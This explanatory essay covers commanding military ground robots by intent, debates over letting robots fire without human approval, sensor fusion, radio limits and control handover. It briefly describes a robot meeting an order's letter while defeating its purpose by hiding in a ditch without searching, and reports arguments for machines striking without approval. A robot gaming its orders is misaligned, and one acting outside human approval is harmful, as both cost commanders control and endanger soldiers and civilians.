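When a robot sees the possible armoured vehicle in the tree line, it sends a text and can move along behind a hedge for a clearer view without asking. If the only good view is from an open field, it must ask permission first. If the radio fails then, the robot stays hidden, and the brigade may have to plan its crossing around an unconfirmed vehicle. The platoon leader has accepted that risk because surprise matters more on this mission. A leader who cared less about surprise could let the robot break cover after five minutes without an answer.

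A robot could obey this whole table without understanding the commander's intent. The intent matters in situations the table doesn't cover, for instance if the robot finds fresh mines at the ford or a column of refugees walking towards it. A sergeant would immediately see that both affect the crossing. To do the same, software would have to connect what the robot's cameras detect with the reason for the search.

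### Which principles carry over to machines

In 2020, the security researcher Robert Bunker went through the US Army's seven principles of mission command and asked which of them a machine could follow. The Croatian brigadier Mladen Viher summarises his verdicts in a review, Viher (2020). Hepworth and colleagues went back over six of the seven and were more optimistic:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
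| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

According to Viher, Bunker thinks machines can accept risk because software can calculate an action's possible outcomes. They can share an understanding of a problem's logic but not of its moral side. Machines can follow intent and orders and take initiative only when the problem is mathematically well defined, as in chess, go or poker. As a battlefield gets more complex, their decisions become much worse than a person's. Bunker rules out mutual trust with machines because trust is partly an emotion and grows out of shared experience.

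Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust, but think one-way confidence may be enough. A commander can come to rely on a robot that has performed well within known limits, even though the robot does not trust the commander. One-way confidence seems right for route-finding, but it works less well for mistakes, because mutual trust is partly meant to make subordinates willing to admit them. Engineers would have to design a robot to report its own errors.

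The evidence for their other changes is weaker. They cite recent advances in AI, and programs that take instructions in ordinary English have improved a lot since 2020, so Bunker's comparison with board games is out of date. But they also rely on the evacuation story, in which they assumed the robot had the abilities in question. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have not measured, formalised or even defined a machine's side of shared understanding, which makes a plain "yes" hard to defend.

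Risk acceptance is also harder than both assessments suggest. A program can estimate that crossing a field carries a 20 per cent chance of detection, but someone has to decide whether a better picture is worth that chance. At the river, the danger is mainly to the soldiers who cross later, so a person should set the threshold for acceptable risk.

In the same month as Bunker's paper, a US Air Force major reached a more favourable conclusion. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that the seven principles are a wise guide to using such weapons because they keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. Michael and Bunker disagree less than it appears, because Michael asked whether the principles help a commander use a machine, while Bunker asked whether the machine can meet them. A commander can benefit from writing a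 clear intent even if the robot only follows the limits attached to it.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that a machine may not grasp what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues reply that it needs only a working model of the mission, its goals and its limits. To build that model, engineers have to translate the order into something software can act on. One tool Hepworth and colleagues propose for this is Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary that lets people and machines exchange roles, effects, constraints and the reasons for decisions. A former commander of airmen wrote in War on the Rocks in 2026 that, after failing at first, he had learned to give intent to AI agents in his basement, and that the agents were "imperfect and occasionally strange". His trials were informal, and software on a robot scout at a riverbank also has to match the words of an order to what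 its cameras see.

A back brief would show the platoon leader that the robot had recorded the wrong boundary, but not that it had misunderstood the purpose, because a program can repeat a sentence correctly and still apply it badly. The platoon leader could learn more by asking what the robot would do about mines at the ford. Engineers could also run the same order through hundreds of simulated riverbanks, a test that would be impossible with a sergeant. People misunderstand orders too, and US trainers find that commanders often give human scouts unclear guidance, but a sergeant can notice that an order makes no sense and ask about it.

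A robot may also follow the letter of an order and defeat its purpose. If the platoon leader tells it only to avoid detection, its best solution is to stay hidden in a ditch without searching. Hepworth and colleagues give a milder example, a supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might conclude that it has grown fond of him, which could lead them to trust it for the wrong reasons, when its software is giving too much weight to familiar data in choosing whom to follow.

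Proponents of commanding by intent would give the software constraints and preferences that reflect the same legal, ethical and military considerations as the commander's own decisions. They accept that designers may not be able to predict what the software will do in every case. This unpredictability is a reason to treat goals and limits differently. A commander wants the robot to follow a boundary to the letter and can test whether it does. Literal obedience is a problem mainly with goals such as "stay hidden", which must be balanced by a second goal, such as a minimum area to search.

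Critics also object that nobody can hold a machine to account. According to AUSA, the US Army association that published his paper, Bunker writes that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Supporters reply that a commander who delegates control keeps command and so still answers for the result. Hepworth and colleagues add that accountability should rest on the controls of a whole unit and not just on one operator.

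These replies address who is accountable after something goes wrong, though whether they close the "responsibility gap" is a legal question. Accountability also restrains people before they act, and the replies offer no substitute for that. A sergeant making a decision knows he can lose his rank for abusing his latitude. A robot has no career to lose, so the army has to get the same restraint by testing the robot and withdrawing permissions after failures. Spreading accountability across a unit could also make it harder to find who made the mistake. Written limits and a log of the robot's actions would help, because an investigator could then check whether the commander set a bad limit or the software failed to follow a good one.

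Command by intent also leaves open who decides to shoot. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* gives sample orders that range from reconnaissance "to identify the enemy" in a defined area to finding and destroying targets there, in a major war with no civilians present. A commander can use the reconnaissance order and still require a soldier to make every decision about force, as in the order at the river.

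### From operating robots to commanding them

*Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* (Lafontaine, 2019) describes Command of Robotic Systems, a US Army programme that worked on some of these ideas well before the Army had its current robots. Its researchers asked two sergeants with long experience of scout missions to plan four reconnaissance scenarios that robots might help with. They wanted to learn which parts of the work mattered most to scouts, and so which capabilities to develop first. Rob Beckinger, a computer scientist on the programme, hoped that robots would become helpers "instead of a ball and chain".

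At that stage, however, the programme was mostly about helping people make decisions. A colleague of Beckinger's said the team was concentrating on the information soldiers would need for teleoperation, such as radio coverage, terrain and enemy locations. A planning exercise with two sergeants can help engineers decide what to build, but it isn't proof that a robot can follow intent.

Rowland and Hester, the retired soldiers who argued in September 2026 that close control does not scale, expect armies to adopt command by intent in stages. According to Military Times, they see soldiers moving from supervising several robots to coordinating mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and then to commanding whole formations. At the river, a soldier would first drive one robot and later watch four of them search. The platoon leader would then coordinate the robots with crewed vehicles. Finally,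 the leader would give a whole group of robots the intent, and they would divide the far bank among themselves.

Supervising more robots mainly requires better driving software and displays, but commanding a formation by intent also requires software that can turn a purpose into tasks. Hepworth and colleagues expect a machine to do this by splitting its mission into parts and delegating them to other machines. They would also give each robot something like a rank to show what it is fit to do. Soldiers may not welcome a robot that outranks them. In a study that Hepworth and colleagues cite, US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people.

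Most of the Ukrainian robots Rowland and Hester studied are still at the first stage, and the two writers do not claim that armies are close to the last. They want brigades to start training at their home bases with large numbers of autonomous systems before the technology is perfect, so that units find the failures before going to the Army's big training centres. An Army Research Laboratory study of autonomous reconnaissance and screening supports their caution, listing shared understanding between soldiers and robots, which mission command depends on, among the subjects that need more research.

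The Army has also begun to train leaders to use robots. Murnin (2026) reports in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* that the first trial run of the Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. A cavalry squadron runs the three-week course, and the Army planned three trial runs for the fiscal year. The course is meant for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants, especially those returning to units likely to have robots. The course director recommends that sergeants first complete the Army's scout leader course or its battle staff course.

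Students spend the first week on ground robots and then plan an operation as a company commander, while an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to their plan. In the second week they study small drones, radio frequencies and the effects of terrain and weather, and plan a defence. The third week covers leadership and ethics and ends with an attack. The course should teach leaders what robots can and cannot do, which they need to know to set sensible limits. Murnin's outline does not mention practice in writing those limits or testing how a robot's software interprets them. Students could practise on the evacuation order by finding its gaps and rewriting it before the radio fails.

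## The case for letting robots act without waiting for approval

Even commanders who command by intent expect a robot to request approval when it reaches a limit. Some soldiers and engineers think an army that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. They want robots to take at least some actions, possibly including firing, as soon as their software detects a reason to act. They usually assume the enemy will do the same. According to Task & Purpose, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of US Army Futures Command, says China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI.

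### The SESU simulations

Much of this argument goes back to System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a completed programme that DARPA ran with the US Army. According to DARPA's *SESU*, the programme aimed to help a unit of 200 to 300 soldiers, equipped with many cheap autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles, disrupt a much larger enemy. Experts discussed it at an Army conference in October 2020, under rules that kept the speakers anonymous. The main account of what they said is Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020), published that November.

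The Army put soldiers in charge of simulated robot swarms. Once a swarm had a mission, it could organise itself, recognise threats and deal with them. A SESU expert said the soldiers "constantly want to interrupt" the swarms. To get approval for a shot, a robot had to send a soldier a picture and wait for the soldier to look at it and press a button. The expert called this "an eternity at machine speed" and predicted, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose."

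Supporters of command by intent point out that approval also depends on a working radio link. The soldier needs at least one clear picture of the target, so the link must carry more than text.

These are reasonable concerns, but the published evidence for them is thin. Breaking Defense gives no figures for how often soldiers interrupted the swarms or how often the interrupted side lost. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reported that interruptions made units lose to companies with less human involvement, but the Breaking Defense article it cites gives this only as the expert's prediction.

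The simulation was also radically simplified. Its software could recognise targets, which AI could not yet do reliably in the real world, according to Breaking Defense. If the software rarely mistook a target, soldiers checking its choices would have had almost no errors to catch, and the simulation would have counted the time that approval takes without counting the mistakes it prevents.

### Tactics no person would think of

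The experts also worried that an AI under constant human direction would do only what humans can think of. Programs for chess, go and StarCraft have made moves that no person had imagined. Most of the unusual moves a program tries fail, but it can play thousands or millions of games and keep the few that work. At the river, such a program might learn to drive one robot noisily along the road so that a hidden vehicle turns its turret and reveals its position.

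This is a good reason to let software search for tactics, but a weaker reason to let it skip approval during a mission, because the trial and error happens beforehand, in simulation. Officers could review a promising tactic, try it on a training ground and authorise it before the robots leave. They would lose the benefit only if they forbade every tactic they didn't devise themselves.

Commanders would have good reason to test a tactic learned in simulation before using it. Go has fixed rules and a clear result, but a tactic from a simplified battle may depend on something the simulation got wrong, such as enemy crews who always look towards a noise. If a robot moves unexpectedly, friendly troops may also shoot at it because nobody told them to expect it there.

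A senior Army scientist at the conference drew a different comparison, to the car computer that decides how much fuel to inject at each moment. The scientist said people must not take part in those decisions. That seems right for a robot's steering and braking. But the decision to shoot is much rarer, and engineers can't test it millions of times on real enemies.

### A delay of twenty seconds

Approval can take longer than a vehicle stays in view. In an invented example, an armoured vehicle leaves the tree line, crosses a gap and disappears behind a barn, so the robot can see it for 12 seconds. The robot takes 6 seconds to send a picture, a soldier inspects it for 10, and the reply takes 4. The approval arrives after 20 seconds, 8 seconds after the vehicle disappeared.

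Radio delay can matter as much as the soldier's speed. Telling the soldier to hurry would not help much here, because the two messages take 10 seconds in total, which leaves 2 seconds to judge the picture. If the messages took only 1 second in total, the soldier could inspect the picture for the full 10 seconds and still answer in time.

Putting the soldier on the loop would not make the check any faster, because a veto would also take 20 seconds and the robot would already have fired. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, similarly argues that short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

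The same delay has very different effects on a scout's other decisions:

| Decision | Cost of waiting 20 seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Turn the camera to follow the vehicle | High: at 40 km/h, the vehicle has moved about 220 metres |
| Reverse into cover under fire | High: the enemy may destroy the robot |
| Send a short warning | Low if the crossing is hours away, high if the vehicle is driving at friendly soldiers |
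| Take a detour or launch a drone | Usually low |
| Call for artillery | Low for a parked vehicle, and shells may take more than 12 seconds to reach a moving one anyway |
| Fire the robot's own gun | High: the target is gone |

A commander can let the robot track the vehicle with its camera or reverse into cover without asking, because both actions are urgent, neither uses force, and the robot can usually undo them. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, also separates reversible actions from irreversible ones and argues that a single "human in the loop" rule for everything ignores the difference. Firing the gun is the hard case because it is both urgent and irreversible, but scouts should rarely need to do it.

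### Evidence since 2020

Some of what SESU simulated now exists. DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to develop tactics that turn a swarm commander's intent into algorithms the robots can use. The last of its six field experiments with real swarms took place at Fort Campbell, Tennessee (DARPA, 2021). The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), had argued that directly controlling each robot in a swarm would be counterproductive and probably impossible, so people should direct the swarm as a whole. That argument is convincing for hundreds of robots but less so for the four at the river.

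A search-and-rescue experiment in Australia shows more clearly how human intervention affects real ground robots. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve half-hour missions in which three or four robots searched for 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin. Two expert operators took turns. In half the missions the operator could redirect or drive the robots, and in the other half the robots decided where to go.

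Teams with an operator in charge found 90 of 96 objects, and robots working without one found 81, which appears to include two found just after time ran out. Most of the gap came from one pair of missions, in which a narrow passage delayed the robots working alone and they found 7 objects, while the team with an operator found 14. The results were much closer on the other courses, so operators helped most when a robot was stuck.

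The operators had some of the same habits as the soldiers in SESU. One recalled an earlier run in a cave where operators who didn't trust the robots took control, rolled them and damaged the hardware. Both operators became less inclined to intervene after watching the robots work alone. Armies could reduce needless interruptions by training operators, while still requiring approval for important decisions.

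Even when the robots searched alone, a person had to confirm what they found, because the software produced many false alarms. After a robot detected an object, the operator took an average of 68 seconds to look at the image, or 103 seconds when also directing the robots. The team wasn't aiming for fast review, but these times make the hypothetical 20 seconds seem optimistic. They also suggest that operators have more time to check targets when robots need less help with driving.

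Human-controlled robots have had some success in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes armed ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025, with soldiers controlling them remotely and reloading them every 48 hours. But both sides in Ukraine still rely mainly on human operators, so this doesn't show what would happen against an enemy whose robots act without waiting for approval. The same article warns that approval can become meaningless when there are more targets than anyone can review.

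The US Army has not adopted the SESU experts' conclusion about giving up control. According to Defense Daily's *AFC Chief ‘All In’ On AI*, General Rainey, who later led the command that hosted the 2020 conference, wanted AI to inform commanders but said that letting it make decisions would be "a disastrous mistake". The Fort Knox trial followed this approach.

### How far the recent proposals go

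In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Petraeus, a retired general, commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. He and Flanagan expect whole formations of drones and ground robots to adapt their plans and strike without waiting for approval, even when jamming cuts their communications.

Petraeus and Flanagan would still have commanders set the area, duration, permitted targets, forbidden actions and conditions for aborting before a mission. Commanders might let machines attack armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would watch the machines while the communications links worked, could recall them, and would keep decisions such as whether to escalate. This is close to command by intent, except that the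 commander approves a kind of target in advance rather than each shot. Petraeus and Flanagan accept that systems with this much autonomy from launch exist "only in fledgling form".

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that any military that still has humans approve or supervise its machines' actions will lose the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. He imagines millions of drones controlled by artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He thinks specialised military AI would have much the same effect if general AI arrived late.

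Even Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people, although he would let machines respond to an attack without authorisation. Officers would also write the commander's intent, which he expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. They would have to include any moral limits from the start, because he expects the system to pursue the intent ruthlessly. Much could go wrong with even a two-line order to an evacuation robot, so a document that long would be extremely hard to check for gaps. A platoon leader would also find little guidance in his argument for a crossing where nothing has to happen for hours.

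In *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande (2026) argue more narrowly that the US military should start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises now, because Russia learns from every autonomous system it uses. Their account of Russia is inconsistent. They first say that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They would also extend the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which would put more systems under the Pentagon's rules.

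### When acting faster makes things worse

Acting faster helps only if the target is correct. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A robot acting on the same inputs could have made the same mistake sooner.

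Ramos concludes that people must keep making the decisions to kill in ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians and rubble. He thinks autonomous weapons may work better in the open ocean or high in the air, where there is less to confuse them. His story is also evidence against relying on human judgement, since an experienced leader with excellent support made the wrong judgement. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. Such software would speed up the check while keeping a person involved.

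Fast mistakes can also spread. If the four robots at the river run the same software, all four may mistake the same wreck for a tank and fire before anyone notices. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) mentions a US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone for three minutes and it capsized a tugboat. An enemy could also cause mistakes on purpose, for instance by towing a decoy past the robots so that they fire and reveal their positions.

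Petraeus and Flanagan themselves warn that two sides' autonomous systems could return each other's fire and escalate a fight within minutes, without any commander intending it. This matters most on a tense border before a war. During a war, an early shot from a robot scout is more likely to spoil a local plan. If the robot at the river fires at the vehicle in the gap, it may destroy the vehicle, but it also gives the enemy a reason to watch the ford. If the robot stays hidden and reports that the vehicle is behind the barn, the brigade can attack it later or cross somewhere else.

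People who favour faster action can answer some of these objections with limits that a commander approves beforehand. The platoon leader might forbid all fire before the crossing and then order: "From 5 a.m. to 6 a.m., fire on armoured vehicles moving along the road towards the ford. Do not fire within 500 metres of the farm. After two shots, stop and ask." By then the enemy probably knows about the crossing, and a vehicle that reaches the ford could kill soldiers within seconds, so the case for acting at once is much stronger than it is with a stationary shape in the trees at 3 a.m.

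The order would still not prevent every bad shot. The software could mistake a tractor on the road for an armoured vehicle, and a damaged friendly vehicle turning back to the ford would fit the description. The two-shot limit would reduce the harm from such a mistake only if it applied to all four robots together, which requires them to stay in contact with each other. The time limit is more dependable, because each robot can stop at 6 a.m. by its own clock even if nobody can reach it.

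## How vehicles share sensor data and hand over control

Robots need to stay in contact to keep to a shared limit on shots. They also need contact to send pictures and locations to their crews quickly and accurately, and to let a second crew take over a robot mid-mission if necessary.

### From the camera to the map

Suppose a robot on the far bank has just picked up the possible armoured vehicle in the tree line. The detection reaches the platoon leader in roughly these steps:

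1. The robot's software finds a shape in the camera image and labels it.
2. The software estimates where the object is.
3. The robot sends a message with the label, the location, the time and perhaps a picture.
4. Software in the control vehicle compares the message with reports from other vehicles and either adds a new object or updates an old one.
5. A crew member, or the software, may point another robot's camera at the same place.
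6. A symbol appears on the platoon leader's map.

Estimating an object's location is difficult. An ordinary camera measures direction but not distance, so the software needs the robot's position, the direction of the camera and the distance to the object, any of which can be wrong.

The robot's position usually comes from GPS. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* (Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues) describes a 2008 US Army experiment at Fort Bliss, Texas, in which soldiers drove a robot from a moving armoured vehicle. The engineers had to plan for GPS "pops", when the receiver loses a satellite and the robot's reported position can jump even though the robot has not moved. The reported position of everything the robot is looking at then jumps too.

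An error in direction matters more at long range. If the robot's compass is wrong by 2 degrees, an object 800 metres away will appear 28 metres to one side of its true position.

A laser rangefinder can measure the distance to an object, but some armoured vehicles carry sensors that detect the beam. Without a laser, the software can estimate distance from how steeply the camera looks down at the ground. This method is much more accurate from an aircraft. From a height of 500 metres, an error of 0.05 degrees shifts an object 800 metres away by about 1.5 metres. A camera on a ground robot may be only 2 metres high, so on flat ground it looks almost horizontally. The same error could then put the object anywhere from about 600 to 1,200 metres away.

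The platoon leader therefore needs to know how uncertain a location is. STANAG 4586, a NATO agreement on how control stations communicate with drones, lists details that a drone can send with its pictures. In a draft of the third edition, these include the camera's position and angles, the target's location and the estimated error in that location. The draft marks some of these details as suggested for anyone who has to interpret the pictures, but not the error estimate. A manufacturer could follow every suggestion and still produce a map on which a location accurate to 5 metres looks the same as one accurate to 200 metres.

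### One vehicle or two

Location errors can make one vehicle look like two. If two robots see it from roughly the same direction, and one places it 28 metres too far left and the other 10 metres too far right, their reports will be 38 metres apart.

A simple program might merge any two reports that are less than 50 metres apart. That would give the right answer here, but it would also count two tanks parked 30 metres apart as one. With a limit of 20 metres, the program would usually keep the tanks separate, but it would count the single vehicle as two. A better program compares the gap between the reports with the error expected in each, which it can only do if the robots send error estimates.

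Movement also causes duplicates. A vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour covers 11 metres each second, so if a report takes four seconds to arrive and the software treats it as new, the symbol will be 44 metres behind the vehicle. Robots should therefore send the time of each observation, and their clocks must agree. NATO's method for setting the clocks is accurate to about 10 milliseconds, and the vehicle moves only 11 centimetres in that time. This problem is therefore largely solved as long as the clocks stay synchronised.

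A more dangerous mistake is to count one observation twice. Suppose the first control vehicle forwards the robot's report of a tank to the second, and both send it to brigade headquarters. If the copies no longer show which robot made the observation, officers there may think two robots saw the tank independently and be much more confident in the report than they should be.

The remedy is to keep the name of the original sensor and the time of the observation with every copy. NATO defines fusion almost the opposite way, as blending information from several sources so that the origin of the individual items should "no longer be apparent". That may suit a general who wants a simple picture of a whole front, but an officer deciding whether to shell a tree line needs to be able to retrieve the original image.

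### Pointing a second camera or a weapon

Sensor cueing means using one vehicle's detection to point another vehicle's sensor or weapon at the same place. At the river, a second robot might see the suspicious object from the side, where fewer branches cover it. NATO's settings for drones include one that keeps a camera on a chosen position and another that keeps it on a target.

The second robot's camera may still miss the object. Suppose the reported location could be wrong by 40 metres to either side, and the second robot is a kilometre away. At that distance, a view 2 degrees wide covers only 35 metres and could show an empty stretch of hedge, which an operator might take as proof that the first robot was wrong. A view 5 degrees wide covers 87 metres, enough to include the object, though the object appears smaller. The camera should therefore start with the wider view and zoom in once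 the operator has found something.

Pointing a weapon requires much more accurate data than pointing a camera. In the NATO agreement, "targeting" means reporting a position accurately enough for a weapon to use it. A position good enough for a camera may not meet that standard, so software should not pass it to artillery automatically.

Army leaders want it to be easy to share sensor data and hand over control. In 2023, Major General Curtis Buzzard, who then commanded Fort Moore, said that soldiers should be able to "seamlessly control and hand-off targets and capabilities across a formation", according to DefenseScoop's *‘The simpler, the better’*. For cameras, faster sharing is better, but a short pause before anyone fires is useful because it lets the two operators check that they are looking at the same object.

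### What a radio link can carry

How much the crew can see depends on the radio link. The illustrative figures below compare a slow link, such as a robot might have behind a hill or under jamming, with a fast one. They leave out encryption, lost messages and other traffic, which would all make the times longer.

| What the robot sends | Size | Time at 100 kilobits per second | Time at 5 megabits per second |
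| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short text report | 200 bytes | 0.02 seconds | Almost none |
| Image crop | 50 kilobytes | 4 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Full, detailed image | 1 megabyte | 80 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Ten seconds of video at 2 megabits per second | 2.5 megabytes | 200 seconds | 4 seconds |

A 50-kilobyte crop (400 kilobits) takes 4 seconds to send on the slow link. Live video at this quality needs 20 times the link's capacity, so a crew with only the slow link can't drive the robot using that video, even if the commander would prefer teleoperation.

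Robots that share a link also have to wait for each other. If all four send a cropped image at once, the last one arrives after 16 seconds, so it makes sense to send every text report first and then the most urgent image.

Engineers like small crops, such as the one the operator received at Fort Knox, because they are quick to send. The robot could add a blurry 10-kilobyte picture of the whole scene in less than a second, which might be enough to show a farmhouse next to the object. Compressing the crop more heavily would also save time, but it could remove the details that distinguish a tank from a tractor.

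A link with enough capacity for video can still deliver it late, especially if the signal passes through a satellite or several relays. A remote operator therefore sees where the robot was a moment ago, and the steering command takes time to travel back. If the total lag is half a second and the robot moves at 10 metres per second, it travels 5 metres before the command takes effect. At 2 metres per second it travels only 1 metre, so one solution is to drive slowly. That may be fine for clearing mines, but a scout needs to cross open ground quickly.

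Another solution is to let the robot do the precise steering. The engineers at Fort Bliss built a mode in which the soldier moved a distant point on the route and the robot worked out the nearer part of the path. A half-second delay matters very little when the point is far ahead.

However, the robot could avoid only the obstacles it could detect. Its laser sensor could pick up the barrels on the course but not the traffic cones, which were too low, so the soldier had to notice the cones and steer around them. In one part of the course, the robot had to weave between cones 15 metres apart. At 16 kilometres per hour, its top speed on the course, it would have travelled about 2 metres during half a second of lag. Delay therefore remains a problem for obstacles that the robot misses.

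### Handing over a robot

Handover is the transfer of control of a robot or its sensors from one operator or vehicle to another. A crew might hand over a robot because it has driven out of radio range, or because the crew is tired or under attack. A careful handover has six steps:

1. **Request.** One crew asks to give up or take over the robot, and says whether this means the driving, the camera or both.
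2. **Check.** The system checks that the new crew has authority to control the robot and a working link to it.
3. **Transfer.** The new crew receives the robot's state, such as its position, fuel and faults, along with its current orders and limits.
4. **Acceptance.** The new operator reads this information and agrees to take over.
5. **Confirmation.** The robot starts obeying the new crew and reports this to both crews.
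6. **Release.** The old crew gives up its controls.

NATO's messages for drones cover much of the technical side of handing over control. They include a request for authority and a reply, a message to coordinate the change of data link, and a report on the status of the handover. The U.S. Army has since expanded the messages its own drones use, partly to make handover more robust when several aircraft are involved at once.

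The authority check also guards against an enemy taking control of a robot. "We don't want one being taken over by a potential adversary," General Rasch said in Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*.

During a handover, a robot may end up with two controllers if it accepts commands from the new crew before it stops accepting them from the old one. One operator could try to reverse it into cover while the other tries to drive it forward. To prevent this, the robot should store the identity of a single controller and ignore driving commands from anyone else.

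A robot may also end up with no controller if the old crew releases it before the new crew has a working link and each crew believes the other is in charge. The old crew should keep control until the robot confirms the change.

Even then, the confirmation may get lost, and the robot may already be obeying the second crew while the first still thinks it has control. Asking the first crew to acknowledge the confirmation doesn't fully solve this, because the acknowledgement can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain. The crews don't need this certainty, because the robot's own record determines who controls it. A crew in doubt can ask the robot again and give no orders until it replies.

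The hardest handover failure to notice is when the new operator doesn't understand the situation, since every message may have arrived correctly. Alban and colleagues cite 1998 research arguing that automation can make it difficult for a driver to take back control of a vehicle. A new operator is even worse off than that driver, because they missed the earlier part of the mission. On the Fort Bliss course, an operator who took over halfway and didn't know that the robot failed to detect low obstacles might have let it drive into the cones.

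The new operator also cannot watch what happened earlier, because two minutes of the video in the table would take 40 minutes to send over the slow link. The previous operator has to summarise what happened, and needs to know which parts matter.

NATO's rules require a system to let the operator hand control to a station with a qualified operator. But each armed force decides who is qualified, and testers don't have to check the receiving operator's qualifications. A control station could therefore pass all its tests and still transfer control of a robot to someone who has never operated one.

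### When a control vehicle must withdraw

Suppose the first control vehicle at the river runs robots 1 and 2, and the second runs robots 3 and 4. Robot 2 is hidden in a ditch on the far bank, watching what may be an armoured vehicle. At 3.20 a.m., shells start landing near the first control vehicle, and its crew has about two minutes to leave.

The first crew asks the second to take both robots. The authority check is almost instant because the platoon leader authorised either vehicle to control any of the four robots before the mission. The link check shows that the second vehicle has a good signal from robot 1, but a low hill blocks most of the signal from robot 2, so only text gets through.

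The second crew takes over robot 1 immediately. For robot 2, the crew could drive to a better position first, use a drone as a relay, or take over with text alone. Text is enough for now because robot 2 only has to stay hidden and keep watching. The crew would need a better link to check a picture or teleoperate the robot.

The crews also have to transfer the robot's orders accurately. Robot 2 has already used 9 of the 15 minutes of delay that the platoon leader allows it. If the second vehicle's software restarts the count at zero, the robot could build up almost 24 minutes of delay without the software detecting that it had exceeded its limit.

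Past refusals also matter in a handover. Ten minutes earlier, robot 2 asked to cross a field for a better view. The first crew refused because a mine-clearing team was about to reach the ford, and the movement might have drawn attention to the team. If the system transfers only unanswered requests, the new crew won't see that refusal. The robot may ask again, and the new crew may well approve because it wants a better picture.

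The first operator briefs the new operator by radio: "Robot 2 is in the ditch east of the ford. Possible armoured vehicle in the tree line, not confirmed. Don't let it cross the field, because our mine-clearing team is at the ford." The new operator repeats this back. Robot 2 signals that the second vehicle now controls it, and the first crew releases it and drives away. Nobody approves any new action during the handover. If the robot had a gun, the crew would lock the gun until the new operator was ready.

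The handover could still produce a duplicate on the map. If the first vehicle's software labeled the suspicious object "track 17" and the second vehicle's software gives it a new number, the platoon leader may see two possible tanks. The object should keep its original number when control of the robot passes to the second vehicle.

If a shell destroys the first vehicle before the handover, nobody can release its robots to the second crew. The platoon leader needs to set a rule for this in advance, for instance that the second crew may take over once the first has been silent for 60 seconds. A shorter wait would give the robots a controller sooner, but the second crew might then take a robot from a crew that had only briefly lost radio contact. Each robot should also store its own orders and recent refusals so that the new crew can retrieve them. If neither vehicle can reach a robot, the robot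 has to follow its lost-link behaviour, which is its set of instructions for when contact fails.

### NATO's five levels

NATO wrote STANAG 4586 because its members had bought drones that used different radio links, data formats and control stations. The agreement describes five levels of interoperability, meaning how much one country's or unit's control station can do with another's drone. The right-hand column applies them to robot 2 before the handover:

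| Level | What the other station can do | What the second crew could do at the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | Get robot 2's picture from the first control vehicle |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly | Get the picture from robot 2 itself |
| 3 | Control and monitor the sensor | Point robot 2's camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | Drive robot 2 |
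| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | Send robot 2 out and bring it back in |

The levels describe access and are independent of autonomy, so a fully teleoperated drone can meet level 5. The last level is important for aircraft because take-off and landing are difficult, but it matters much less for a robot that drives off a trailer.

In an older version of the list, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels*, a station that could fly the aircraft could also control its sensor. The third edition separates the two, so one crew at the river could drive robot 2 while the other pointed its camera. That would divide the work, but the driver might reverse behind a hedge just as the camera operator was about to identify the object. The platoon leader would have to say who has priority.

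Two systems at the same level may still be unable to work together. NATO gives the example of two drones that both allow direct reception but use different data formats. It also warns that following the agreement "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability, because the agreement does not cover operators' skills or procedures. NATO has updated the agreement since the draft. EverySpec's *STANAG 4586* (2012) dates the final third edition to November 2012, and GlobalSpec, another catalogue of standards, lists a version from April 2017.

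### Standards for ground robots

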